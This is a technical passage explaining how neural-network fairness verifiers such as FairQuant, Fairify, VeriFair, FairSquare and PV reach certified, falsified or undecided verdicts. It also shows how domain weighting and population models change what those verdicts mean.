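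| Interview score | Years of experience | Limits for women | Limits for men | Result | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0–3 | 0.72 to 1.07 | 0.12 to 0.60 | Fair | 4 (13.3%) |
| 2 | 4–5 | 0.40 to 0.56 | −0.20 to −0.04 | Unfair | 2 (6.7%) |
| 1 | 4–5 | −0.20 to −0.04 | −0.80 to −0.64 | Fair | 2 (6.7%) |
| 1 | 1–3 | 0.12 to 0.44 | −0.48 to −0.16 | Unfair | 3 (10%) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | Undecided | 1 (3.3%) |

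FairQuant only halves ranges, so it would reach these regions in smaller pieces, but it would still certify 80 per cent, falsify 16.7 per cent and leave 3.3 per cent undecided. The last pair is unfair, but it stays undecided no matter how often FairQuant splits, because the man's score is exactly 0 and FairQuant's conditions require limits strictly above or below 0.

### When FairQuant stops splitting

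Real domains are far too large to split down to single pairs, so FairQuant records each region's depth (the number of splits that led to it) and applies two rules to regions that the limits leave undecided.

FairQuant stops splitting at depth 20, where a region covers about a millionth of the domain (1/2²⁰). In the German credit domain, which has 435 trillion possible individuals, such a region still contains about 415 million of them on average. Twenty splits are also few for data with many attributes. With age protected, the German credit data have 19 other attributes, so FairQuant can halve each of them once and has one split left over. It therefore matters that FairQuant splits on the most influential attributes.

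From depth 15 onwards, FairQuant also searches for counterexamples before each split. It draws up to ten random people from the region, changes their protected attribute and compares the decisions. If a person's decision changes, FairQuant counts the counterexample and stops splitting the region. The region stays undecided, because one unfair pair proves that not all pairs in the region are fair, but not that all of them are unfair. If FairQuant finds no counterexample, it splits the region as usual.

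Stopping after a counterexample saves time but leaves any fair parts of the region uncertified. ReluVal does this from the start because its default aim is a yes-or-no answer for the whole input range. If FairQuant did the same, ten random pairs from the full hiring domain would probably include an unfair one, and it would stop with nothing certified. FairQuant instead waits until depth 15 before it stops on a counterexample, so each stop leaves at most 1/32,768 of the domain uncertified.

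Like any random testing, the search can miss rare violations, so a region that reaches depth 20 without a counterexample may still contain unfair pairs.

These rules guarantee that FairQuant finishes, because it examines at most about 2.1 million regions. They also make it incomplete, because it leaves regions undecided at depth 20 even if time remains. Kim and colleagues set a limit of 30 minutes per network, and FairQuant always finished sooner. The undecided shares in their results therefore come from the two stopping rules, not timeouts. Raising both depth settings would reduce these shares, but each extra level can double the number of regions.

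### What the shares guarantee

Whenever FairQuant proves a region fair, it adds the region's share of the domain to the certified share. When it proves a region unfair, it adds to the falsified share. The undecided share is whatever remains. Since every certified region really is fair and every falsified region really is unfair, both shares are lower limits on the true ones:

certified share ≤ true fair share ≤ 100% − falsified share

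After two splits of the hiring domain, FairQuant has certified 60 per cent and falsified nothing, so the true fair share is between 60 and 100 per cent. After all the splits, the range narrows to between 80 and 83.3 per cent.

The undecided share is the distance between these two limits. The certified share can fall short of the true fair share by at most this amount, and the falsified share can fall short of the true unfair share by at most the same amount. After two splits, each falls short by 20 percentage points, which together make up the undecided 40 per cent. The calculation does not show how the undecided pairs divide into fair and unfair, so the undecided share is not an estimate of unfairness. However, FairQuant may already have found counterexamples in some of the undecided regions.

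A certified share of 80 per cent guarantees that a network is fair for at least 80 per cent of its domain, but even a certified share of 99.9 per cent doesn't prove individual fairness.

The percentage also depends on how the tool measures a region's size. In the hiring example, Kim and colleagues count pairs, and interview scores of 4 and 5 account for 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40 per cent. Their printed algorithm instead multiplies the widths of the ranges. The range from 4 to 5 has a width of 1 and the full range from 1 to 5 has a width of 4, so the same region comes to 25 per cent.

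When the share is measured by width, the guarantee applies to a domain in which attributes can take any value within their ranges, such as an interview score of 2.7. In that version of the hiring domain, the true fair share is 84.4 per cent. FairQuant could therefore correctly certify more than 80 per cent of the domain, although only 80 per cent of the 30 actual pairs are fair. For attributes that take only whole numbers, a certified share measured by width can thus exceed the share of possible people who are treated fairly. Both methods also give every combination of attributes equal weight, however rare it is. Kim and colleagues note that a user could substitute a realistic distribution.

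### Why stopping early does no harm

The limits above would still hold if FairQuant ran out of time or a user interrupted it. Each proof concerns one region and doesn't depend on any other. The regions overlap only at shared edges, which have no width, so their shares add up. Later splits affect only undecided regions, so as the run continues, the certified and falsified shares can only rise and the undecided share can only fall.

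Any-time bounds are limits that hold at every step of a calculation. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits neurons to compute lower and upper any-time bounds on the probability that a network's output is positive.

Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, adapted the idea behind FairQuant to other kinds of model. Their general version uses a solver to check whether a region contains a counterexample, then marks the region as fair if there is none and splits it if there is one. This gives a lower limit on the fair share that rises during the run. The method gives no upper limit, because it never proves that a whole region is unfair. FairQuant's test for unfair regions can provide an upper limit, but that limit stays at 100 per cent if the test finds no such region.

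Stopping early can still make the limits less informative. FairQuant always processes the newest region next, so it finishes one half of the domain before starting the other. If it stopped halfway, it might not have examined the second half at all. Zhao and colleagues designed a separate method for decision-tree models that processes the largest pieces first, so that the two limits approach each other sooner.

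## Do the verdicts mean the same in every tool?

Fairify and FairQuant can report different results for the same network without either tool being wrong. Fairify would report the hiring network as falsified because it has counterexample pairs. FairQuant certifies 80 per cent of the domain and falsifies 16.7 per cent, so its result for the whole network would be undecided. Both results describe the same behaviour, but "falsified" is a much stronger claim in FairQuant than in Fairify.

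### One unfair pair, or nothing but unfair pairs

In Fairify, "verified" means that no pair in the domain gets different decisions, and "falsified" means that at least one pair does. Kim and colleagues call a network "falsified" only if every pair gets different decisions. They use "undecided" for networks that treat some pairs fairly and others unfairly.

| What is true of the pairs | Result in Fairify | Result in FairQuant |
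|---|---|---|
| All are fair | Verified | Certified |
| Some are fair and some are unfair | Falsified | Undecided |
| All are unfair | Falsified | Falsified |
| The tool did not establish which | Undecided | Undecided |

Most real networks probably belong in the second row, because a network is unfair to every pair only if the protected attribute changes the decision for every person. Kim and colleagues found counterexample pairs in all 32 networks they tested, so all 32 are falsified by Fairify's definition. They are all undecided by FairQuant's definition, since none is falsified or certified.

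A network can count as undecided even when FairQuant has settled its whole domain. Kim and colleagues trained seven networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. FairQuant proved every part of each network's domain either fair or unfair, but the networks still count as undecided because the definition covers any network that is neither 100 per cent fair nor 100 per cent unfair.

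The strict definition makes FairQuant's falsified share a guaranteed minimum for the unfair share of the domain. Adding up Fairify's SAT regions would not give such a minimum, because a region may contain one unfair pair or many. Akash and colleagues make the related criticism that Fairify and similar tools don't distinguish between counterexamples, so a developer can't tell which ones matter most.

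Readers may misunderstand "provably unfair" if they give it its ordinary meaning. Kim and colleagues write that a provably unfair network should not make decisions about anyone in the domain. None of their 32 networks meets their definition of the term, even though FairQuant found 71,012 counterexample pairs in one of them.

### Known to be partly unfair, or not known

The label "undecided" covers two different situations. In some undecided regions, the tool has found a counterexample pair, so the region is not fair, though some of its other pairs may be fair. In others, the tool has found neither a proof nor a counterexample, so every pair may be fair.

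When Kim and colleagues convert Fairify's results into shares, a network proven unfair can look the same as one whose fairness is still open. They count a SAT region as undecided, apart from the one counterexample pair that Fairify found in it. In their rerun of Fairify, the German credit networks GC1 and GC5 are therefore both 100 per cent undecided. But Fairify had found 22 counterexample pairs in GC1, which prove that it is unfair, and none in GC5, whose fairness remained undecided.

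### GC3: 3 per cent fair or 58 per cent fair?

GC3 is a German credit network with only nine hidden neurons. Biswas and Rajan had tested it with sex as the protected attribute. Kim and colleagues protected age instead, which their version of the data reduces to two values. Fairify divided the domain into 201 regions as before and finished in eight minutes:

| Fairify's answer | Regions | Share of regions | What it establishes |
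|---|---|---|---|
| UNSAT | 6 | 2.98% | Every pair in the region is fair |
| SAT | 194 | 96.52% | At least one pair in the region is unfair |
| UNKNOWN | 1 | 0.50% | Nothing |

These results look like a near-complete success or a near-complete failure, depending on how they are summarised. Biswas and Rajan report "coverage", the share of regions with a SAT or UNSAT result, which would be 99.5 per cent here. Kim and colleagues report 2.98 per cent certified and 97.02 per cent undecided. Their falsified share is close to zero because the 194 counterexamples are a negligible part of the German credit domain. Both summaries are arithmetically correct, but neither shows that 96.52 per cent of the regions are known to be partly unfair.

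FairQuant took 6.77 seconds on the same network. It certified 58.44 per cent of the domain, falsified none of it and left 41.55 per cent undecided. It also found 25,963 counterexamples.

The two tools' results are compatible. An average Fairify region of this domain contains about two trillion possible individuals, and a single unfair pair is enough to stop the whole region from counting as fair. FairQuant keeps splitting, so it can separate the fair parts of such a region from the rest. Together the runs establish that nearly all the large regions contain an unfair pair, but that most pairs in the domain are fair. They don't establish how many pairs are unfair, so the share of fair pairs could be anything from 58.44 per cent to just under 100.

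Each tool records at most one counterexample per region, so a tool's count is the number of regions in which it found a violation. Fairify could not have recorded more than 201, while FairQuant creates far more regions and can therefore record more counterexamples. Kim and colleagues nonetheless treat FairQuant's larger count as evidence that it is more accurate.

### Four networks compared

Kim and colleagues ran both tools on a computer with two processors and 4 GB of memory and kept the usual limit of 30 minutes per network. The protected attribute was age for the German credit networks (GC), sex for the census networks (AC) and race, reduced to white and non-white, for the COMPAS networks.

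| Network (hidden neurons) | Tool | Time | Counterexamples | Certified | Falsified, every pair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC3 (9) | Fairify | 8 min | 194 | 2.98% | 0% | 97.02% |
| | FairQuant | 6.77 s | 25,963 | 58.44% | 0% | 41.55% |
| GC5 (124) | Fairify | 30 min | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | FairQuant | 1.24 s | 9 | 99.80% | 0% | 0.19% |
| AC5 (128) | Fairify | 33 min | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
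| | FairQuant | 4 min | 71,012 | 19.12% | 0% | 80.87% |
| compas-3 (600) | Fairify | 30 min | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | FairQuant | 0.30 s | 12 | 98.07% | 1.92% | 0% |

Fairify gives GC5, AC5 and compas-3 the same verdict, and all three are unfair to some pairs. But the networks are very different. GC5 is guaranteed to be fair on at least 99.80 per cent of its domain, while the guarantee for AC5 covers less than a fifth.

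By a rough estimate from the published figures, most of the undecided 0.19 per cent of the domain in GC5 lies in regions where FairQuant found no violation. FairQuant searches for counterexamples only in regions that it has split between 15 and 19 times. If each split halves a region exactly, such a region covers at most 1/32,768 of the domain, so the nine undecided regions with counterexamples cover at most 0.03 per cent in total.

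In AC5, by contrast, the 71,012 regions with counterexamples cover at least 13.5 per cent of the domain, and possibly the entire undecided share of 80.87 per cent. The same calculation for GC3 gives a minimum of about 5 per cent. FairQuant could report the total size of the regions in which it found a counterexample. This would only be a minimum for the partly unfair share, because the random search can miss violations, but it would be more useful than the number of counterexamples.

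FairQuant reported a falsified share of 0 per cent for all 25 networks that Biswas and Rajan collected, although it found counterexamples in every one. One reason is that it stops splitting a small region after finding a counterexample there, so it never reaches any smaller parts in which every pair is unfair. A falsified share of 0 per cent is therefore not evidence that unfair pairs are rare.

FairQuant left nothing undecided in compas-3, probably because the domain is very small. In all seven COMPAS networks, the falsified share equals the number of counterexamples divided by 625, presumably because the domain has only 625 pairs. For compas-3 that is 12/625, or 1.92 per cent. A computer could check 625 pairs one by one almost instantly, even for the largest of the seven networks, which has 10,000 hidden neurons. If the domain is that small, the COMPAS results are good evidence that FairQuant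 can handle large networks, but not that it can do so on large domains.

### Libra, DeepGemini and CertiFair

Three other tools check much the same property but classify the results differently again. Libra, from *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019), works backwards from each possible decision to the inputs that lead to it. It reports bias if people with the same unprotected attributes can get two different decisions. *DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues) merges two copies of the network into one and passes it to an existing verifier, region by region. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) also merges two copies, and uses the merged network to train fairer networks as well as check them.

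| Tool | Fair | Unfair | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libra | Region has no bias | Tool describes the part of the region where bias occurs | "Excluded": region was too complex for the set budget, so the tool did not check it for bias |
| DeepGemini | Region has no counterexample pair | Tool reports a counterexample pair, then splits the region and continues | "Unknown": tool splits the region and continues until time runs out |
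| CertiFair | Domain has no counterexample pair | Tool reports one counterexample pair | No third result defined, as the verifier is complete |

An excluded region in Libra always means "not known". Urban and colleagues illustrate this with a small credit network whose inputs are the amount requested and the applicant's age, which is the protected attribute. Both are scaled from 0 to 1. The user sets a budget that limits how many uncertain neurons a region may have and how small a region may get. In the example, Libra proves the network fair for amounts up to 0.54 and finds bias between 0.54 and 0.75. Above 0.75, Libra excludes the region because too many neurons remain uncertain and the region is already at the minimum size. The result is 54 per cent fair, 21 per cent biased and 25 per cent excluded. A larger budget would let Libra return to the excluded quarter.

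Libra's biased share can be too high for the regions it has analysed, whereas FairQuant's falsified share can only be too low, even though the two look like the same measurement. Libra's figure can be too high because the tool estimates the size of a biased area by drawing a box around it, and the box can be larger than the area.

DeepGemini reports a fairness score, the share of the domain that it has proved fair. Like FairQuant's certified share, this is a lower limit that rises during the run. DeepGemini doesn't divide the rest of the domain into unfair and unknown parts, so a score of 50 per cent could mean that the network is unfair on half its domain, or that it is completely fair and DeepGemini was halfway through checking it.

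The score also depends on DeepGemini's settings. Xie and colleagues tested COMPAS networks with five hidden layers of 50 neurons each, allowing 30 minutes per network. The same networks scored an average of 50 per cent with one method of choosing where to split and 29.17 per cent with another, so the difference reflects only how much DeepGemini proved.

CertiFair's percentage is based on the number of regions, not their size. Khedr and Shoukry create one region for each combination of categorical attributes, such as housing and type of job, and use "certified global fairness" to mean the percentage of regions that contain no counterexample pair. For a German credit network, this percentage rose from 14.81 per cent after ordinary training to 92.59 per cent after training with a penalty for unfairness, while accuracy fell from 75.30 to 72.66 per cent. The fairness percentages are consistent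 with a total of 81 regions, of which 12 had no counterexample after ordinary training and 75 had none after training with the penalty.

That is a large improvement, but the measure depends heavily on how the regions are drawn. If the hiring network had one region for each interview score, three of the five regions would contain no counterexample pair, which gives 60 per cent. With one region for each number of years of experience, all six regions would contain a counterexample pair, which gives 0 per cent. If every pair were its own region, the result would be 80 per cent. CertiFair percentages are therefore comparable with each other only if they use the same regions, and they aren't comparable with shares from FairQuant or DeepGemini.

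### Shares of the domain are not shares of people

Libra and DeepGemini, like FairQuant, normally weight every combination of attribute values equally when they calculate shares of the input domain. Real applicants are not spread evenly over the domain, so a tool can certify a large share of it and still cover few of them.

Suppose a lender offers loans of up to €100,000 and uses a network whose only inputs are the loan amount and the applicant's sex. A verifier certifies every amount of €5,000 or more and leaves smaller amounts undecided. Of the lender's last 1,000 applicants, 800 asked for less than €5,000.

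| Loan amount | Result | Share of the domain | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €5,000 | Undecided | 5% | 800 |
| €5,000 to €100,000 | Certified | 95% | 200 |

The certified share is 95 per cent, but the proof covers only one applicant in five. If the lender extended the domain to €200,000 and the verifier certified the added range, the certified share would rise to 97.5 per cent, but the proof would cover no more applicants, because none had asked for a loan in that range.

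This matters if the share is used as a pass mark. Xie and colleagues suggest that banks could require a fairness score above 95 per cent for networks that approve credit. The lender's network would just miss this mark on the original domain and pass on the extended one, even though it makes the same decisions for the same 1,000 people. Xie and colleagues add that a bank should also judge how severe the violations found are.

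Uneven group sizes within a domain can mislead in the same way. Urban and colleagues tested networks trained on German credit data for age bias and reported separate results for loans of up to €1,000 and for larger ones. Both results are shares of the whole domain, and small loans make up only 4 per cent of it. The median biased share was 0.19 per cent for small loans and 6.72 per cent for large ones, which makes small loans look 35 times as fair. When each is measured as a share of its own part of the domain, the figures are 4.75 and 7 per cent.

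Weighting each region by how many people it is likely to contain would address the problem. Urban and colleagues describe this for their credit example. The biased share rises above 21 per cent if requests between 0.54 and 0.75 are more common than the uniform assumption implies, and falls if they are rarer. The weights have to come from data about applicants, so the share becomes an estimate whose accuracy depends on those data. The proof for each region stays valid whatever the weights. For the lender, weighting by the 1,000 past applicants would cut the certified share from 95 to 20 per cent.

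## How do the verdicts work for group fairness?

Group fairness concerns how often a network decides in favour of each group, so the result depends on how common each kind of applicant is. The verifier usually compares the ratio of two acceptance rates with a threshold, though it can use their difference instead. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) takes its main example from the "80% rule", a US guideline on hiring discrimination. Under this rule, the share of minority candidates who get a job offer should be at least 80 per cent of the share of majority candidates who do.

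If all 60 possible applicants to the hiring network are equally common, the network accepts 28 of the 30 women and 22 of the 30 men. The ratio is 22/28 = 0.786, so the network narrowly fails the 80 per cent rule. If a score of exactly 0 counted as positive, the network would accept 23 men and pass with a ratio of 0.821, even though five counterexample pairs would remain. In a realistic domain, one pair barely changes the rates, so a single counterexample pair does not refute group fairness. The verifier has to measure the rates to return either verified or falsified.

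### Narrowing an interval

The verifier keeps a lower and an upper limit on each rate, so it doesn't need the exact rates. Dividing the lowest possible rate for women by the highest possible rate for men gives the smallest possible ratio, and the opposite division gives the largest. The network is fair if the whole interval between these two ratios lies on the allowed side of the threshold, and unfair if it all lies on the other side. The verdict is undecided while the interval contains the threshold.

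Suppose a lender's network accepts 51 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men, so the true ratio is 0.85. The verifier doesn't know these rates, but it narrows the limits in three rounds:

| Round | Women's rate | Men's rate | Ratio | Must be at least 0.80 | Must be at least 0.85 | Must be at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40–60% | 50–70% | 0.57–1.20 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
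| 2 | 47–55% | 56–64% | 0.73–0.98 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 3 | 50–52% | 59–61% | 0.82–0.88 | Fair | Undecided | Unfair |

With a threshold of 0.85, the network meets the requirement exactly, but the verifier can never prove it because the interval still contains 0.85 however narrow it becomes. This differs from a timeout in a constraint solver, because more time would not help. The lender still knows after the third round that the ratio is between 0.82 and 0.88.

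Three tools obtain these limits in different ways, and their results carry different guarantees.

### FairSquare adds up boxes

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *FairSquare*, describe a tool of that name that treats an acceptance rate as a volume. The user supplies the classifier and a population model, a short program that generates random applicants. In their example, the model draws three numbers from normal distributions:

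- ethnicity, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, where a value above 10 marks the protected group
- college rank, with mean 25 and standard deviation 10, where lower is better and the model adds 5 for the protected group
- years of experience, with mean 10 and standard deviation 5

The classifier hires anyone from a top-five college and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is more than −5. It never uses ethnicity. The protected group's hiring rate must be more than 0.9 times everyone else's.

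Each applicant is a point in a space with one axis per attribute, and the applicants whom the classifier hires fill a region. The probability of hiring is the region's volume, weighted by how common each point is. This is hard to calculate for a region with slanted sides. It is easy for a box, because the model draws the three attributes independently, so the box's probability is the product of the probabilities of its three ranges.

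FairSquare uses a constraint solver to find a box that lies entirely inside the region, adds the box's probability to a running total, and looks for another box that doesn't overlap it. The total is always a lower limit on the region's probability. FairSquare gets the upper limit by filling the space outside the region in the same way and subtracting that total from 1. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017), an earlier paper on FairSquare, describes a version that updates eight such totals in each round and checks whether they are enough to reach a verdict on the ratio.

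In the example, the upper limit on the ratio falls below 0.9, which proves the classifier unfair. The hiring rates, calculated directly from the model, are about 9 per cent for the protected group and 19 per cent for everyone else. Albarghouthi and colleagues then multiply years of experience by five, which makes college rank matter less. The rates rise to about 82 and 87 per cent, and the lower limit on the ratio rises above 0.9, which proves the new classifier fair.

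Both results are proofs, with no probability of error, provided that the population model is right. Albarghouthi and colleagues also show that the limits converge on the exact value, so FairSquare eventually finishes unless the ratio equals the threshold. This can take a long time, because no finite number of boxes fills a region with a slanted side, and the solver might keep returning boxes where there are almost no applicants. FairSquare therefore gives the solver a rough approximation of the population to steer it towards high-probability boxes.

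### VeriFair takes samples

VeriFair, the tool by Bastani and colleagues, draws random applicants from the population model, runs the classifier on each and counts the positive decisions. It doesn't need access to the network's weights. A sample can be misleading, so the user sets an error limit, the highest acceptable probability of a wrong answer.

After n samples from a group, the true acceptance rate lies within a certain margin of the sample rate, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

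margin = √((3/5 × ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + 5/9 × ln(24/δ)) / n)

The first term accounts for repeated checking. VeriFair checks after every sample whether it can stop, and each check adds another chance that an unlucky sample leads to a wrong verdict. Standard formulas would understate this risk because they assume that the user fixes the number of samples in advance.

With an error limit of 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion, each of the two groups gets half of the limit as its δ. The margin is then 4.2 percentage points after 10,000 samples and 0.42 points after a million. With a looser error limit of 10⁻⁵, the margin after 10,000 samples is still 3.4 points, so a very small error limit widens the margin only a little.

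VeriFair needs far more samples when the ratio is close to the threshold. For the lender's network, the formula implies that showing the ratio is at least 0.80 would take about 71,000 samples from each group, if the sample rates match the true ones. Showing that it is at least 0.84 would take about 1.7 million. With a threshold of 0.85, VeriFair would almost certainly never stop.

A "fair" or "unfair" result from VeriFair is therefore wrong with probability at most the error limit. Bastani and colleagues prove that the tool stops with probability 1 unless the ratio equals the threshold or the majority group's acceptance rate is 0, which leaves the ratio undefined. The proof does not bound how long the tool runs when the ratio is close to the threshold but not equal to it.

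Their largest experiment shows how long this can take. The classifier recognises sketches of dogs, and the requirement compares its success rates on dogs drawn in the United States and elsewhere. Other neural networks generate the sketches, and the whole system has about 16 million parameters. The true ratio is about 0.59. With a threshold of 0.85 and an error limit of 10⁻¹⁰, VeriFair finished in 10 to 12 minutes (the paper gives both 606 and 697 seconds). With the threshold at 0.60, it took 84 hours to find the classifier unfair, even with the looser error limit of 10⁻⁵. At 0.59, it had not finished after 96 hours.

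They also compared VeriFair with FairSquare on the 39 problems that FairSquare's developers assembled. Each problem pairs one of 13 small classifiers with one of three population models. The classifiers are decision trees, support vector machines (which separate two classes with a boundary) and neural networks with at most two hidden neurons. The ratio had to be at least 0.85, and each tool had 900 seconds per problem.

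| | FairSquare | VeriFair |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Proof | Error limit of 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Problems settled | 35 of 39 | 39 of 39 |
| Timeouts | 4 | 0 |
| Longest time on a settled problem | 497 s | 190 s |

The tools gave the same verdict on all 35 problems that both settled. FairSquare timed out on the other four, of which VeriFair classified three as fair and one as unfair. Two of those four involved a network with only two hidden neurons, so FairSquare can time out even on very small networks. VeriFair was faster on 30 of the 39 problems.

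VeriFair works poorly for rare groups because it samples from the whole population and discards every sample outside the group it is measuring. In these problems it kept about one sample in five, but for a group that makes up one person in 100,000 it would discard almost every sample.

### Branch and bound on probabilities

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) again aim for proofs but replace the constraint solver with bound propagation. Their tool, PV, splits the domain into boxes much like FairQuant, but turns the results into limits on the acceptance rate. If every score in a box is positive, PV adds the box's probability to the lower limit. If every score is negative, it subtracts that probability from the upper limit. For the hiring network, if all applicants are equally common, FairQuant's first two splits would put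 both acceptance rates between 60 and 100 per cent and their ratio between 0.6 and 1.67.

Unlike FairQuant, PV weights each box by its probability in the population and always processes the most probable undecided boxes next, because settling those would narrow the interval most. It also has no maximum depth, so it continues until the interval no longer contains the threshold or time runs out.

PV's results are proofs if we ignore rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, as Boetius and colleagues do. They prove that PV always finishes if the ratio does not equal the threshold and the probability of a score exactly on the decision boundary is zero. They note that a user can avoid a tie between the ratio and the threshold by making the requirement very slightly stricter. For the lender, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.851 would eventually produce the result "unfair", but only after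 PV had brought its upper bound on the ratio below 0.851.

The proof also requires a splitting rule that keeps returning to every attribute. Always splitting the widest range meets this condition, but with that rule PV solved only eight of 18 test problems within the 15 minutes allowed for each. With a rule that estimates which split will help most, PV solved all 18, but the proof doesn't cover that rule. PV also solved all 18, slightly more slowly, when it split the widest range every tenth time and used the estimate for the rest. The proof covers this combination, so PV is still guaranteed to finish.

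The 18 problems extend the set of neural network problems from FairSquare. They combine three networks, three population models and two requirements, one covering everyone and one covering only people aged 18 or over. FairSquare solved 14 and timed out on the other four. PV took at most 56 seconds on a desktop computer with a 2013 processor. On the 14 problems that both tools solved, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

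These networks have only one or two hidden neurons, so Boetius and colleagues built a harder income-prediction test from newer US census data. Its fairness requirement compares the rates for women and men. The test has eight networks, each with ten hidden neurons, that use between one and eight attributes. PV proved the first seven unfair, taking at most 22 minutes for each. It reached the one-hour limit on the eighth, whose inputs can take 2.4 billion combinations of values.

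Larger networks hardly slowed PV down. It reached a verdict on 19 more networks with four attributes and up to 10,000 neurons, finding two fair and 17 unfair. Boetius and colleagues caution that extra neurons don't help on these data, so the larger networks may have decision boundaries no more complicated than the small ones do. The results are good evidence that the number of attributes limits PV, but weaker evidence that network size doesn't limit it.

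### The assumed population can reverse the result

All three tools prove or estimate a rate for a population that the user describes. The 39 problems combine 13 classifiers with three population models. One model treats sex as independent of the other attributes, while the other two link them. VeriFair found all 13 classifiers fair under the independent model and seven of the 13 unfair under each of the other two.

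The change can be much subtler than this. FairSquare's population models use normal distributions without limits, so they include some people with a negative age. Boetius and colleagues restricted the attributes to realistic ranges and ran PV again. Most results stayed the same, but all four problems on which FairSquare had timed out changed. All four involve the same network with two hidden neurons:

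| Population model | People covered | FairSquare, original population | PV, original population | PV, realistic ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked attributes | Everyone | Timeout | Fair (4 s) | Unfair (2 s) |
| Linked attributes, education capped by age | Everyone | Timeout | Fair (5 s) | Unfair (3 s) |
| Linked attributes | 18 or over | Timeout | Fair (40 s) | Unfair (2 s) |
| Linked attributes, education capped by age | 18 or over | Timeout | Fair (56 s) | Timeout |

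VeriFair had also found the network fair in the two problems that cover everyone, with at most a one in ten billion chance of error from unlucky sampling. Neither that limit nor a proof guards against errors from a population model that includes impossible people.

Bastani and colleagues suggest fitting a statistical model of the population to data. If no model is available, VeriFair can use real applicants as they arrive, but it would then detect unfairness only after the network had made decisions about some of them. Boetius and colleagues advise against fitting the population model to the network's training data and recommend that experts in the field build it. They add that an auditor could deliberately choose a population unfavourable to the network.

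### Individual and group results can disagree

The classifier in FairSquare's hiring example is individually fair with respect to ethnicity because it never uses ethnicity. It is still unfair to the protected group, whose members tend to come from lower-ranked colleges. Similarly, the network in the table above does not take sex as an input, yet it fails the group requirement for women and men under realistic conditions.

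Conversely, a network can pass the 80 per cent rule despite having counterexample pairs. Suppose that only 20 per cent of the hiring network's applicants, among both women and men, have an interview score of 1 or 2, and that these applicants are spread evenly over the possible combinations. The network then accepts 96.7 per cent of women and 86.7 per cent of men. The ratio of 0.90 passes the rule, but all six counterexample pairs remain.

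Boetius and colleagues conclude that individual fairness of this kind is an insufficient standard, since a developer can satisfy it by withholding the protected attribute. This is a strong objection to treating a "verified" result as proof that a network doesn't disadvantage a group. A counterexample pair is still just as informative, because it proves that the protected attribute itself changed a decision, which a ratio of acceptance rates can't show.

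Albarghouthi and colleagues also describe a requirement between group and individual fairness, in which similar people must get the same decision with a probability above a set threshold. A single counterexample pair therefore doesn't refute it, and the result again depends on the assumed population.

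## Why does a verifier run out of time?

A ReLU network either is or isn't individually fair on its domain, and a complete verifier could determine which with enough time and memory. "Undecided" therefore means that a particular tool didn't reach an answer in a particular run. It doesn't mean "undecidable", which in mathematics describes a problem that no algorithm can solve in every case, such as whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop.

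*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) proves that branch and bound, the method behind most current verifiers, always reaches an answer. The method splits a hard problem into easier parts, for example by treating a neuron as active in one part and inactive in the other. The splitting has to end because a network has a finite number of neurons. Once every neuron in a part is fixed as active or inactive, the score is a linear formula and the verifier can solve that part exactly. The proof puts no practical limit on how long this takes.

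### How the number of cases grows

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*). A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known method of finding one or ruling one out can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Fairness is no easier to verify than other properties in the worst case. For any network g, we can turn the question of whether its output can ever be above 0 into a fairness question. We build a classifier with one extra input, sex (0 for a woman, 1 for a man), and the score min(g(x), sex − 0.5), which a ReLU network can calculate. Women always get a negative decision, and men get a positive one exactly when g(x) is above 0. The classifier therefore has a counterexample pair exactly when g can be above 0, so a fast fairness verifier could also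 quickly determine whether g can be above 0.

A network with n uncertain neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. A fairness query contains two copies of the network, which raises the maximum to 2²ⁿ. The table shows how long a computer would need to rule out every combination at a million per second.

| Uncertain neurons | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 seconds | 1 second |
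| 20 | 1 second | 13 days |
| 30 | 18 minutes | 36,500 years |

Real verifiers do much better than this because one calculation can often rule out many combinations at once. But the table shows why a few more uncertain neurons can turn a quick run into one with no realistic chance of finishing.

Robustness queries usually have fewer uncertain neurons because they cover only a small neighbourhood of one input. In the hiring network, if a woman has an interview score of 4 and one year of experience, and both values can vary by 0.5, the sum in h2 stays between −0.7 and −0.1. h2 is therefore always inactive, and the network's output is a single linear formula. Over the whole domain, the sum runs from −1 to 1.8 for women and from −0.3 to 2.5 for men, so h2 is uncertain in both copies.

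Fairness queries can also include people who score exactly at the decision threshold of 0, whereas every input in a robustness query may score well above it. If attributes can take any value in their ranges and a network accepts some women and rejects others, some women must score exactly 0. A tool that computes separate bounds for women and men, as FairQuant does, can never certify a region containing such a woman, however small the region is.

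### Thirty hours of Z3

To measure what Fairify adds, Biswas and Rajan first gave the full formula for each network directly to Z3, with a limit of 30 hours. Z3 settled one network, AC6, and returned UNKNOWN for the other 24. The answer for AC6 was presumably SAT, since Fairify found counterexample pairs in it.

Biswas and Rajan then split the domain into regions without pruning the network and got the same result. They conclude that the networks are hard to verify because they are complex. Splitting alone leaves every neuron in Z3's formula, but it helps FairQuant, which recalculates its limits for each new region.

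The number of neurons doesn't fully explain the baseline results, though. AC1 and AC6 both have 45 neurons by Biswas and Rajan's count, in the same number of layers, yet Z3 finished only AC6. AC8 has just ten neurons, so its two copies allow at most about a million combinations of cases. Z3 didn't finish it in thirty hours, which is about a tenth of a second per combination. Some of the delay is probably because Z3 is a general-purpose solver not designed for neural networks.

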